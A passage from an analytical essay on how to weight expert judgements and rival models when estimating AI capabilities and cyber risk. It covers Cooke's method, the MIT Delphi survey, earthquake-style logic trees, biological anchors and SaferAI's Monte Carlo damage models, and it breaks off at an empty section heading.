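Performance weights are most clearly useful when a panel includes someone unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's method to weight the answers of several LLMs. Equal averaging did well when all the models were strong but became fragile when some were noisy. Human panels may have the same problem. SaferAI had to exclude two of its pilot experts by hand because they had misunderstood the questions. If there are only a few seed questions, it would be safer to use them to catch unreliable answers than to decide whether one competent expert should get 30% of the weight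 and another 20%.

### Seed questions for AI capabilities

A good seed question closely resembles the real one and has an answer the expert can't look up. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal as a question whose answer is unknown at the time but will become widely known later. Seed questions can also be about the past. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator wrote seed questions about historic price changes and then asked the experts about future ones.

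An analyst of AI capabilities could do something similar with results that testers have collected but not yet published. Experts could estimate how many times in ten attempts a new model will complete AISI's 32-step attack, or what its 50% time horizon will be. Lorenz and Fritz tested their simulated panels this way by hiding one system's benchmark score.

Uplift trials could provide better questions because they measure what people achieve with AI. If a panel had predicted the results of the 2025 biology trial, the analyst would have learned which experts foresaw how few novices would finish the core tasks. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before cybersecurity uplift studies and suggest checking other estimates against data from companies that track attacks. They warn that AI systems and attack rates are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to say what caused any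 change.

Such trials are rare, so most seed questions would have to be about benchmarks. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may know little about ransomware gangs. The answers also share a common cause, so if a new model is far better than anyone expected, an expert's ranges could be too low on all 20 questions. The classical model would treat that one surprise as 20 separate failures. An expert's record from 2025 may also be a poor guide to their judgement in late 2026, if they succeeded by assuming a rate of progress that no longer holds.

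### Specialists or forecasters

Without good seed questions, analysts sometimes weight experts by their credentials, and have to choose between specialists in a field and generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. Specialist knowledge can improve calibration. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on both calibration and information when the questions were technical. It is much less clear whether this advantage extends to unprecedented events, and most specialists lack the track record that practised forecasters have.

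Whether specialists or forecasters should get more weight probably depends on the question. A malware specialist should get more weight on whether an LLM that solves a given puzzle could write a working exploit. A forecaster may be better at judging how many criminal groups will adopt a new tool within a year, because past technologies provide a guide. SaferAI drew on both by having specialists make the estimates and superforecasters question their reasoning.

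Weighting every expert equally is still a choice of weights, because it gives larger groups more influence. The Forecasting Research Institute's biology study had 46 specialists and 22 forecasters, so a simple average of all 68 would give specialists about two-thirds of the weight. An analyst can avoid this by reporting the groups separately, then showing the result of giving each group half the weight.

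### The MIT Delphi survey

The largest recent expert panel on AI risk shows how much a pooled number can leave out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with 272 experts from 37 countries. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

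The study covered 24 types of risk, and experts judged the severity only of those in which they said they had expertise, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for a future with no additional measures against AI risks and once for a future with "pragmatic" ones.

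With no additional measures, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21.0%. With pragmatic measures, both averages fell to about 12%, and the average for every risk was still at least 5%.

These figures are equal-weight linear pools. The 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which Saeri and colleagues calculated by bootstrapping. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Many readers will take it as the range of expert opinion, but it would shrink towards zero width as the panel grew, even if the experts still disagreed completely.

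The individual answers must vary far more than the interval around their average. About 120 participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. An interval this wide around the average of that many answers implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is larger than the average. In a hypothetical split where three-quarters of the experts said 6% and the rest said 68%, the average and the interval would be almost the same as the published ones, but the median would be 6%. Saeri and colleagues do report that experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe.

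The paper's main chart shows the average distribution for each risk across the five levels of harm. This average is a mixture of the experts' distributions, so it includes the probability that pessimists put on catastrophe. But, like any average, it can't show whether the experts agreed. A plot with a dot for each expert would show this, and Saeri and colleagues have published the data needed to make one.

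Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies, and they use 10% only as a reference level. Small changes to the definitions of harm, or a different sample of experts, could move some risks across it. False information, for example, averages 12.8%, but its interval starts at 8.9%. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts and less well calibrated than forecasters.

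Much of this caution is missing from the project's website. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states as its first finding that 18 of the 24 domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The next sentence attributes this to the experts' judgement, but a reader who stops at the headline would think the probabilities had been measured.

Combining the 18 figures into a chance of at least one catastrophe requires knowing how the risks are related. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the combined chance would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they all depended on the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this combined probability, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

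## How are weights set on rival models and scenarios?

The two groups in SaferAI's pilot gave different answers because they disagreed about what hacking puzzles measure. An analyst can write down such rival assumptions, make a separate estimate under each, and give each assumption a branch weight, instead of weighting the experts by how much to trust them. Engineers who estimate earthquake risk have done this for decades with a diagram called a logic tree. OpenQuake's *logic trees*, a guide for users of earthquake-modelling software, traces the method to a 1984 paper by Kulkarni and colleagues.

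### Three assumptions about system X

Suppose nobody has yet run system X on the full network task, and the main evidence is its good scores on short hacking exercises. The analyst's estimate then depends on how much of that skill they expect to carry over to a longer task.

| Assumption | Branch weight | Chance that system X succeeds | Weight × chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test skill carries over fully | 0.2 | 40% | 8.0% |
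| It carries over partly | 0.5 | 15% | 7.5% |
| It barely carries over | 0.3 | 2% | 0.6% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 16.1% |

The weighted mean is 16.1%. The standard deviation between branches, which measures how far the three estimates typically lie from that mean, is

√(0.2 × 23.9² + 0.5 × 1.1² + 0.3 × 14.1²) ≈ 13 percentage points

This covers only the uncertainty about which assumption is right, but each estimate also has its own range. If the standard deviations within the three branches are 12, 7 and 2 points, the overall standard deviation rises only to about 15. More than three-quarters of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) still comes from differences between the branches, so research on how well test skill carries over would be more useful than refining the estimate within any one branch.

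A full logic tree has many of these junctions, called nodes. A second node for system X might cover whether success at one step makes success at the next more likely, with weights of 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no. The analyst calculates a result for every path and multiplies the weights along the path to get its weight. The path "carries over fully" followed by "yes" gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The number of paths grows very quickly as nodes are added, and the tree for PEGASOS, a study of earthquake hazard at Swiss nuclear plants, had about 10²⁶.

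### How earthquake analysts justify their weights

In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other organisations responded by sponsoring the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a procedure for such studies in 1997. The current version is in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

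SSHAC studies come in four levels of increasing cost. At level 3, a team of specialists builds one logic tree and holds at least three workshops. At the first, participants identify the issues that affect the hazard most and the data available on them. At the second, scientists who favour rival models defend them in front of the team and discuss the weaknesses of their own arguments. The team then drafts a tree with provisional weights, and at the third workshop a panel of independent reviewers questions the team's reasons. At level 4, each expert builds a separate tree, and a facilitator combines them, usually with equal weights.

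The team must justify in writing every weight and every model it leaves out. It aims to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and its outer limits. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove a team has achieved this. Assurance comes from following the procedure and from the reviewers' approval.

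NRC also tells teams not to give a small weight to a model they consider indefensible just to include every view. If one branch predicts losses 1,000 times as high as all the others, giving it a weight of 1% makes the mean about 11 times as high. But NRC warns that ranges can also be too narrow, for example because experts consider only published models. Adding more published models doesn't necessarily help, since they may all give similar results. AI analysts have the same problem if they fill a tree with ten forecasts that all extrapolate METR's time horizons. Instead of adding models, some earthquake projects scale a single "backbone" model up and down to cover the plausible range.

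NRC also recommends that early in a study, the team should see how much each assumption affects the result but not the result itself, which might bias the team's judgement. This would suit AI developers well, because a developer that could see which weights put its model below a danger threshold would be tempted to choose them.

Most developers could not complete a full SSHAC study before a release, but they could still write down a reason for each weight, ask someone to argue for each branch, and have an outsider question the result.

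### Is a weight a probability?

Multiplying each estimate by its weight and adding the results is valid if the weights are probabilities. The branches must then be mutually exclusive (no two can both be right) and collectively exhaustive (one of them must be right). Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that real logic trees can meet these conditions. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, explain why the conditions conflict. Adding models makes a tree more complete, but it also makes it more likely that two branches are versions of the same idea, which is then counted twice.

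Double counting is especially likely if the analyst treats a weight as a grade for merit. Suppose a colleague splits system X's "barely carries over" branch into two, one for unfamiliar tools and one for unfamiliar networks. Both ideas seem as good as the original, so each gets a grade of 0.3. The grades now add up to 1.3, and rescaling them to sum to one lowers the mean from 16.1% to 12.8%, even though nobody has learned anything new about system X. If the weights were probabilities, the two new branches would have to share the original 0.3, and the mean would stay the same.

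Analysts who treat a weight as a probability disagree about what it is the probability of. Zanetti and colleagues find three answers in the earthquake literature: that the model is correct, that it is the best available, or that it is the one that should be used. If "correct" means true in every detail, the weight on any simplified model should be zero. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this is a problem only for people who think the branches of a logic tree represent models as "true". The weights can still be probabilities if each is the probability that its model is the one that should be used.

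Musson's reading makes the arithmetic usable, but the analyst has to specify what the model is for. Zanetti and colleagues cite work by Grandori and colleagues showing that one model may be more reliable for the shaking expected once in 50 years and another for the shaking expected once in 475. Similarly, the best model of system X's results on short exercises may not be the best model of the full task. Rival definitions should not be treated as branches, because they describe different quantities. For instance, a weighted average of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol would not be a meaningful estimate of any of them.

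### When the mean matches no branch

Earthquake analysts also disagree about what to report from a completed logic tree. Some say that the mean of the branch results is the hazard and that percentiles do not belong in a probability calculation, while others report the percentiles. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, call these positions irreconcilable and use biased coins to explain the difference.

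Tim has two coins, which land heads 30% and 40% of the time. Tom has three, with rates of 70%, 70% and 80%. If someone picks Tim or Tom at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, about 54% of the tosses will be heads in the long run. But if that person uses the same unknown coin for every toss, the long-run rate will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, so it can't be 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues argue that earthquake hazard resembles the second case, since the same model should apply every year. They conclude that the whole distribution is more informative than its mean.

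System X also resembles the second case. Its test skill carries over to the full task to some fixed but unknown degree. If one of the branches is exactly right, 1,000 runs would produce about 400, 150 or 20 successes, not the 161 implied by the mean. For the next run alone, 16.1% is the right probability. For ten runs, the mean gives an 83% chance of at least one success, but the correct figure, calculated in each branch and then averaged, is 66%. Using the mean overstates the chance because it leaves out the possibility that system X would fail almost every time.

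Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that a weight no longer has a specific probabilistic meaning once analysts use the whole distribution. That seems to go too far. An analyst can believe that one of several coins has a 25% chance of being the one in use, report every coin's rate of heads, and still use the weighted average to bet on a single toss.

With the original weights, system X's mean happens to be close to the middle branch. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the mean is 22.4%, which falls between the estimates of 15% and 40%. If each branch has a narrow range, a success rate near 22% is unlikely under all three. Zanetti and colleagues call a related difficulty the "no one's model" problem: there may be no expert who believes the combined result, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for it. SSHAC assigns this responsibility to the people who combine the judgements.

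### How much the weights matter

The evidence rarely determines weights precisely, so the analyst should show what happens when they change.

| Weights (fully / partly / barely) | Mean chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 16.1% |
| 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 22.4% |
| 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 11.0% |

All three sets of weights are reasonable if the only evidence is a score on short exercises, yet the highest mean they produce is twice the lowest. Reporting "16.1%" alone would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

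Changing one input at a time also helps show how much each one matters. Moving 0.1 of weight from "barely" to "fully" raises the mean by 3.8 points, while cutting the "barely" estimate from 2% to 0.2% lowers the mean by only about half a point. The analyst therefore has good reason to think hard about the weight on "barely" and little reason to refine its estimate. NRC cautions that branches with little effect on their own may have a noticeable effect in combination.

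New evidence can change the weights through Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the probability of the evidence under that branch and then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose testers run system X on the full task ten times and it always fails. The chance of ten failures is 0.6% if skill carries over fully, 20% if it carries over partly and 82% if it barely does. The weights become about 0.004, 0.286 and 0.711, and the weighted mean falls from 16.1% to 5.8%.

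Zanetti and colleagues describe the same method for earthquakes, along with its main weakness. Most of the data come from small earthquakes, so analysts have to assume that a model that predicts those well will also predict large ones. AI analysts make a similar assumption when they give more weight to a model of progress because it predicted results on short tasks, then use it to forecast performance on tasks that take people months.

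### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the funder Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known weighting of rival assumptions in AI forecasting. Cotra asked how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She based six answers on comparisons with biology.

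| Basis for the amount of computation | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| One human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| A network comparable to the brain, trained on tasks with quick feedback | 20% |
| The same, with slower feedback | 30% |
| The same, with very slow feedback | 15% |
| A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10% |

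The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra set aside the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of the six was right. She combined these assumptions with forecasts of spending, computing costs and better algorithms to reach a median date of around 2050.

The branches gave very different amounts of computation, roughly 10²⁴ operations for one human childhood and roughly 10⁴¹ for all of evolution. A weighted mean of these amounts would have been about 10⁴⁰, determined almost entirely by the evolution branch, which had a weight of only 10%. Cotra avoided this by giving each assumption its own distribution, spread over many powers of ten, and combining the distributions.

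Some of the low values have since turned out to be too low. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, count three notable AI models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by the end of 2021, and none of them transformed the economy. This rules out only the lowest part of the childhood branch, because Cotra's distribution for it extended well above 10²⁴.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to around 2040, partly because training on tasks with quick feedback had come to seem more plausible. That amounts to moving weight between branches. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation biology uses is a poor guide to what machines need, because machines would use it so differently. If he is right, all six branches share this mistake and reweighting them can't fix it.

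### Exponential or faster growth

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assigned weights to different ways a trend might continue. One of the models behind its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate when AI systems would match the best human programmers. The model allowed for exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and for faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The group gave the faster growth a little under half of the weight and gave a smaller share to growth slower than exponential.

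The two main branches soon diverge. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for all the doublings on the faster branch, including the first, is

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T

If the first doubling takes five months, exponential growth multiplies the time horizon by about 1,000 in 50 months. The faster curve does so in 33 months and reaches infinity at 50 months.

In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. One of titotal's main objections was that even a drastic change to the starting time horizon has little effect on the faster curve's forecast date, because all the curve's doublings together take at most ten times as long as the first. titotal also argued that the curve matched METR's past data poorly and that the forecasters had given too little justification for it.

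Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, defended faster-than-exponential growth by arguing that an AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. This is a fair argument that the exponential curve must eventually fail if such systems are possible, but it doesn't show that the change has begun or that 10% is the right figure. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the curve in the example reaches infinity after 100 months instead of 50. If each takes 20% less, it reaches infinity after 25 months. The forecast may therefore depend as much on this percentage as on the weight given to the faster-growth branch.

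The project accepted some of titotal's criticisms and replaced the model in December 2025. In the new version, users can vary the number that sets how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. This is an improvement on choosing between named curves because it also allows intermediate values.

### Two growth rates averaged into one

Kumar and Manning used weights to forecast how many AI models will exceed the computing thresholds in regulations such as the European Union's AI Act. They had two estimates of annual growth in the computing power used for AI. The first, based on historical data on training, was 6.3-fold. The second, from a forecast written for *AI 2027*, was 3.4-fold, based on growth in the number of chips, their efficiency and the share of them used for AI.

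Kumar and Manning gave the historical rate a weight of 0.25 and the forecast, which was lower, a weight of 0.75, citing the detailed analysis behind the forecast. They call this choice subjective. Detail is a weak reason to give the forecast three times the weight, since a detailed forecast can still be wrong. NRC's list of common biases includes overrating a possibility because there is a "good story" for it.

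They then averaged the two rates to get 4.1 and added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The historical rate of 6.3 is more than four standard deviations above 4.1, so the simulation would almost never use it, even though its stated weight is one in four. Keeping the two rates separate would have given a standard deviation of about 1.3.

Averaging the rates also lowers the mean outcome, because growth compounds. Over four years, growth of 3.4 times a year multiplies computing power by about 134, and growth of 6.3 times a year multiplies it by about 1,575. The weighted average of these outcomes is 494, but growth at the averaged rate of 4.1 gives 283. To see what each assumption implies, an analyst should calculate its outcome before averaging.

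Kumar and Manning also publish results for other weights. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models above each threshold by the end of 2028. The thresholds are measured in arithmetic operations used for training.

| Weights (6.3 / 3.4) | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 150 | 64 | 15 |
| 0.25 / 0.75 (main forecast) | 165 | 81 | 27 |
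| 0.33 / 0.66 | 178 | 87 | 30 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 195 | 101 | 41 |

Between the first row and the last, the count above 10²⁵ rises by 30%, while the count above 10²⁷ nearly triples. The weights therefore matter much more to a regulator using the higher threshold than to one using the lower. Every row uses a single averaged growth rate, so none shows what would happen if the historical rate continued.

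Some assumptions have no weights attached but matter as much. Kumar and Manning had to assume what share of each year's training computation goes to the largest model. They favoured low shares because they expect more developers to compete at that scale. When they instead treated every share from 5% to 50% as equally likely, the median above 10²⁵ fell from 165 to 137, a bigger change than reducing the weight on the historical rate from 0.25 to 0.1 produced.

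### A weight for "none of these"

If the weights on the listed models and scenarios sum to one, no weight is left for an assumption that nobody has thought of. For example, an analyst who weighed different interpretations of GPT-4 Turbo's first score on software flaws could have missed the effect of a better scaffold. Analysts can allow for such surprises by reserving some weight for "none of these", as Cotra did.

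A reserve doesn't lend support to a model that the analyst has examined and rejected, unlike the token weights that NRC warns against, but it has no estimate attached. If the quantity being estimated is a probability, the analyst can still calculate limits on the overall mean. If system X's three branches share 90% of the weight in their original proportions, they contribute 14.5 percentage points to the mean. The missing branch, which has the other 10%, could have any success rate from 0 to 100%, so the overall mean lies between 14.5% and 24.5%.

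If the analyst drops the reserve and scales the other weights back up, the mean returns to 16.1%. This assumes that the unknown branch would look like the average of the known ones, but surprises may well be more extreme. A very large reserve makes the range too wide. With a 40% reserve, the mean for system X could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, and the analyst would do better to look for the missing assumptions. No formula gives the right size for the reserve, but a record of how often past trees left out something important would help. The analyst should also say what evidence would point to the unknown branch, such as a result that every named branch makes very unlikely.

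### Planning for each scenario without weights

Some analysts would rather not average scenarios at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, advises planners to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, rather than optimise around point estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. Defence planners already prepare this way for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

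Sarma and colleagues have good reasons to distrust precise probabilities in this field. Few forecasts about advanced AI have reached their target dates, so forecasters have little record to learn from. They also report that a survey question's wording can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision, because a 20% chance of some event doesn't show whether a given policy would change that chance.

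One suggestion is to attach triggers to plans. For example, if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, planners should revise any plan that assumes slow progress. This resembles updating branch weights, except that planners agree on a response in advance rather than calculate a new probability.

For system X, an analyst could compare three plans under each assumption. The invented figures below are total costs in millions of dollars, including safeguards and expected losses from attacks. The staged plan starts with basic safeguards and adds stronger ones if early tests go badly.

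| Plan | Skill carries over fully | Partly | Barely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic safeguards | 61 | 11 | 2 |
| Strong safeguards | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| Staged safeguards | 19 | 10 | 5 |

The staged plan never costs more than $3 million above the cheapest option, so a planner could reasonably choose it without settling the weights. It also has the lowest average cost under all three sets of weights tried earlier, so the choice doesn't depend on whether "fully" gets 0.1 or 0.4.

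Without the staged plan, the choice would again depend on the weights. Strong safeguards are cheaper on average with the original weights ($14.8 million against $18.3 million), but basic ones are cheaper with weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 ($11.5 million against $14.2 million). A planner who refuses to state weights still has to choose, and choosing basic safeguards means accepting a $61 million cost if skill carries over fully. Deciding which scenarios are "plausible" enough to plan for also requires a rough judgement of probability. Looking at each scenario separately is a good way to find a plan that works in all of them, but if there is none, the planner needs at least approximate weights.

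## How do ranges carry through from capability to harm?

The losses from attacks in the last table depend on much more than system X's success rate. To put a range around annual damage, an analyst has to combine ranges for how many people attack, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. The method used to combine these ranges can change the result as much as the estimates do.

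### Four factors and a simulation

SaferAI's cyber models, which Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, multiply four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

SaferAI first fits the Beta and PERT curves described earlier to each expert's bounds. It then uses a Monte Carlo simulation to carry the uncertainty through the multiplication. The computer picks an expert, draws a random value for each of the four factors from that expert's curves, and multiplies them. It repeats this many times, so values the expert thinks likely come up often and extreme ones rarely. To get a 90% range, the analyst removes the lowest and highest 5% of the results.

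The table shows invented figures for attacks that use system X. Each factor follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which makes the arithmetic easy to check.

| | 5% bound | Median | 95% bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 20 | 50 | 125 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| Damage per success | $0.25 million | $1 million | $4 million |
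| Annual damage, multiplying each column | $0.4 million | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Annual damage, drawing each factor independently | $2.7 million | $20 million | $151 million |

Multiplying the bounds gives a range that is far too wide if the uncertainties in the factors are independent. All four factors would fall below their lower bounds only once in 160,000 draws, because a low value for one is usually combined with a middling or high value for another. The range of $0.4 million to $1 billion would therefore contain about 99.9% of the results instead of the intended 90%.

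For independent lognormal factors, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is

R = exp(√((ln R₁)² + (ln R₂)² + …))

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the same ratio for each factor. In the example they are 6.25, 4, 6.25 and 16, which gives 57. Damage per success is the most uncertain factor, but learning its exact value would still leave a ratio of 19. When several factors are uncertain, research on one of them narrows the final range less than people might expect.

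### Five steps in a row

The chance that an attack succeeds is usually a product too. SaferAI divides an attack into general steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and normally includes a step only if failing at it would end the attack.

If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If each step has a 30% chance, it is 0.24%, and if each has a 70% chance, it is 17%. If an analyst gives each step a 90% range of 30% to 70%, using a symmetrical Beta distribution, the range for the whole attack depends on how the uncertainties about the steps are related.

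| Doubts about the five steps | 5% bound | Median | Mean | 95% bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 6.6% |
| Rise and fall together | 0.24% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 17% |

Multiplying the bounds is right only in the second row, where if one step is easier than expected, every step is easier by the same amount. If the steps are independent, the range is much narrower. The mean is also lower, because five high values are then very unlikely to occur together.

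The truth for AI capabilities probably lies between the two rows. If testers failed to bring out a system's full ability, they will have underestimated its help at many steps at once. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an explicit probability of this failure would dominate every other input to their models, but they left it out. Each run of the simulation uses one expert's answers throughout, which preserves some of the connection between steps, but it still draws each of that expert's factors separately. If that expert has misjudged the AI system in general, the simulated range will be too narrow.

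Dependence between the results of an attack's steps is separate from dependence between doubts about their success rates. Even if every rate were known exactly, an attacker who passes one step might be more likely to pass the next. SaferAI allows for this by asking for the chance of success at each step given success at the step before. If the first step succeeds half the time, and anyone who passes it has an 80% chance at each of the remaining four, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. An expert who ignored the condition and answered 50% for every step would estimate 3.1%.

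Some steps offer a choice of routes. If an attacker can try two routes with a 20% and a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3) = 44%

This assumes that the routes fail independently. If one good defence blocks both, so that the harder route works only when the easier one does, the chance of success is 30%. Wrongly assuming independence underestimates an attack's chance of success when every step is necessary and overestimates it when there are alternative routes. Murray and colleagues also leave out a "leak" term, which would allow for success by routes outside the model.

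### Mean or median?

If an analyst thinks that 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally credible values for the yearly chance of a disaster, the median is 1% and the mean is 3.7%. The mean is the right figure for the chance of a disaster next year, for the same reason that it was right for system X's next run. The mean depends heavily on the highest value. Raising 10% to 20% would increase the mean to 7.0% and leave the median unchanged.

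The geometric mean of the three values, which is the cube root of their product, is also 1%. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 forum essay by Froolow, used a geometric average for its headline result. It combined uncertain estimates for a chain of steps and put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1.6%. Replies to the essay questioned the choice of average and pointed out that a single chain leaves out structural uncertainty.

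The choice of average matters because adding independent uncertainty to the steps in a chain lowers the geometric mean without lowering the arithmetic mean. If five steps each have a 50% chance, the whole chain has a 3.1% chance. If each step's chance is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others, the arithmetic mean for the chain is still 3.1%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.24%. The risk is tiny in most of the possible cases and large in a few. This is useful to know because research might reveal which case applies, but someone who has to decide before then still faces a 3.1% chance.

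A geometric mean can still be a sensible way to pool experts' answers, as the discussion of the logarithmic pool showed, but treating it as the average over the possible true values causes problems.

Structural uncertainty can matter even more. A simulation varies the numbers within a chain of steps, but every draw assumes that catastrophe requires exactly those steps. If an analyst gave 80% weight to that chain, with a risk of 1.6%, and 20% weight to a model with fewer obstacles, with a risk of 20%, the overall risk would be 5.3%, and most of it would come from the model with the smaller weight.

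### What SaferAI's models found

SaferAI modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It estimated expected annual damage in each at three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best systems of late 2025, and a hypothetical system that solves every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues found that the 2025 systems increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. Expected damage was higher still with the hypothetical system.

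The seven increases are weaker evidence than seven separate studies would be. Simulated experts based on a single LLM supplied the estimates for every scenario except ransomware against small businesses, so any general bias in that LLM would affect eight of the nine results.

To see where the increases came from, SaferAI credited each factor in proportion to the logarithm of its growth. For example, if AI multiplied attackers by 1.5, attempts per attacker by 1.1, the chance of success by 2 and damage per success by 1.2, total damage would grow about fourfold. The chance of success would get half the credit, attackers 29%, damage per success 13% and attempts per attacker 7%. In SaferAI's results, no single factor was the main driver in every scenario. Attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to limits such as infrastructure and the risk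 of attracting the police.

SaferAI also used Borgonovo's delta to measure how much of the uncertainty in total damage came from each factor. This measure compares the overall distribution with the distribution that would remain if one factor were known. Again, no single factor explained the spread. One would expect this from the invented figures for system X, and it means no single study is likely to settle the size of the risk.

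In almost every scenario, the range of expected damage widened as AI capability increased. Part of this widening is automatic, because tripling every possible loss also triples the dollar gap between the bounds, even though the analyst is no less certain in relative terms. The longer tails in the human experts' estimates, described earlier, are better evidence of growing uncertainty because Murray and colleagues adjusted for scale. However, those estimates come from only nine experts and cover one scenario.

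The human estimates also show how far a mean can be from a typical result. In the ransomware scenario, the mean lay above the middle half of the distribution at both AI levels, so at least three-quarters of the simulated results were below it. Error bars that show only the middle half, as SaferAI's do, leave out the results that pull the mean up.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the models can help with relative questions, such as which defences to prioritise. Using the models this way is reasonable for large differences that remain when the estimator changes. It is less safe for small differences between scenarios, because the simulated experts tend to narrow lopsided ranges, which can by itself lower a mean.

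### Tails, feedback and defenders

SaferAI asks experts for the mean damage per attack and their uncertainty about it. The mean is hard to estimate when losses have a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. If 99% of attacks cost $0.1 million and 1% cost $90 million, the mean is about $1 million, ten times the cost of a typical attack. An expert who pictures a typical attack will estimate far too low, and the simulation will carry that error into the total. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the tail separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a certain amount, which an expected value doesn't provide.

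That would require a second loop in the simulation. The outer loop would draw the uncertain rates, as SaferAI's simulation does now, and the inner loop would simulate individual years at those rates, including random variation from year to year.

The models also don't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. In the system X example, a correlation of 0.8 between the logarithms of these two factors would raise the mean from about $43 million to $55 million and widen the 90% range to $1.9 million to $205 million. Copulas, a statistical tool, can add such links without changing the curve for each factor, but SaferAI decided against them for simplicity.

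Attacks could multiply once they became very profitable, while heavy losses would push companies to improve their defences. A critic in the online discussion of SaferAI's work considered this kind of feedback too important to leave out. The models hold defences fixed, which could lead them to overestimate harm if defenders also use AI. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, which will lead to an overestimate if the developer's safeguards work. Murray and colleagues note that adding a factor for the chance of getting access could correct this.

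SaferAI's modellers agreed that the static treatment was probably the biggest drawback. They replied that copulas would require experts to estimate more numbers, and that bad estimates might do more harm than leaving the links out.

The critic's stronger objection was that the simulation can hide disagreement among experts. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about total damage, they must disagree with the model that the modellers chose to connect the two. The modellers answered that experts who estimate the total directly may each be imagining a different scenario, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. Both points are good, and the best response is probably to ask experts for the total as well as the parts, which the modellers hope to try. If an expert's direct estimate differed greatly from the total implied by their separate answers, that would be a reason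 to examine the model, though it wouldn't show which figure was wrong.

### A bioterrorism estimate

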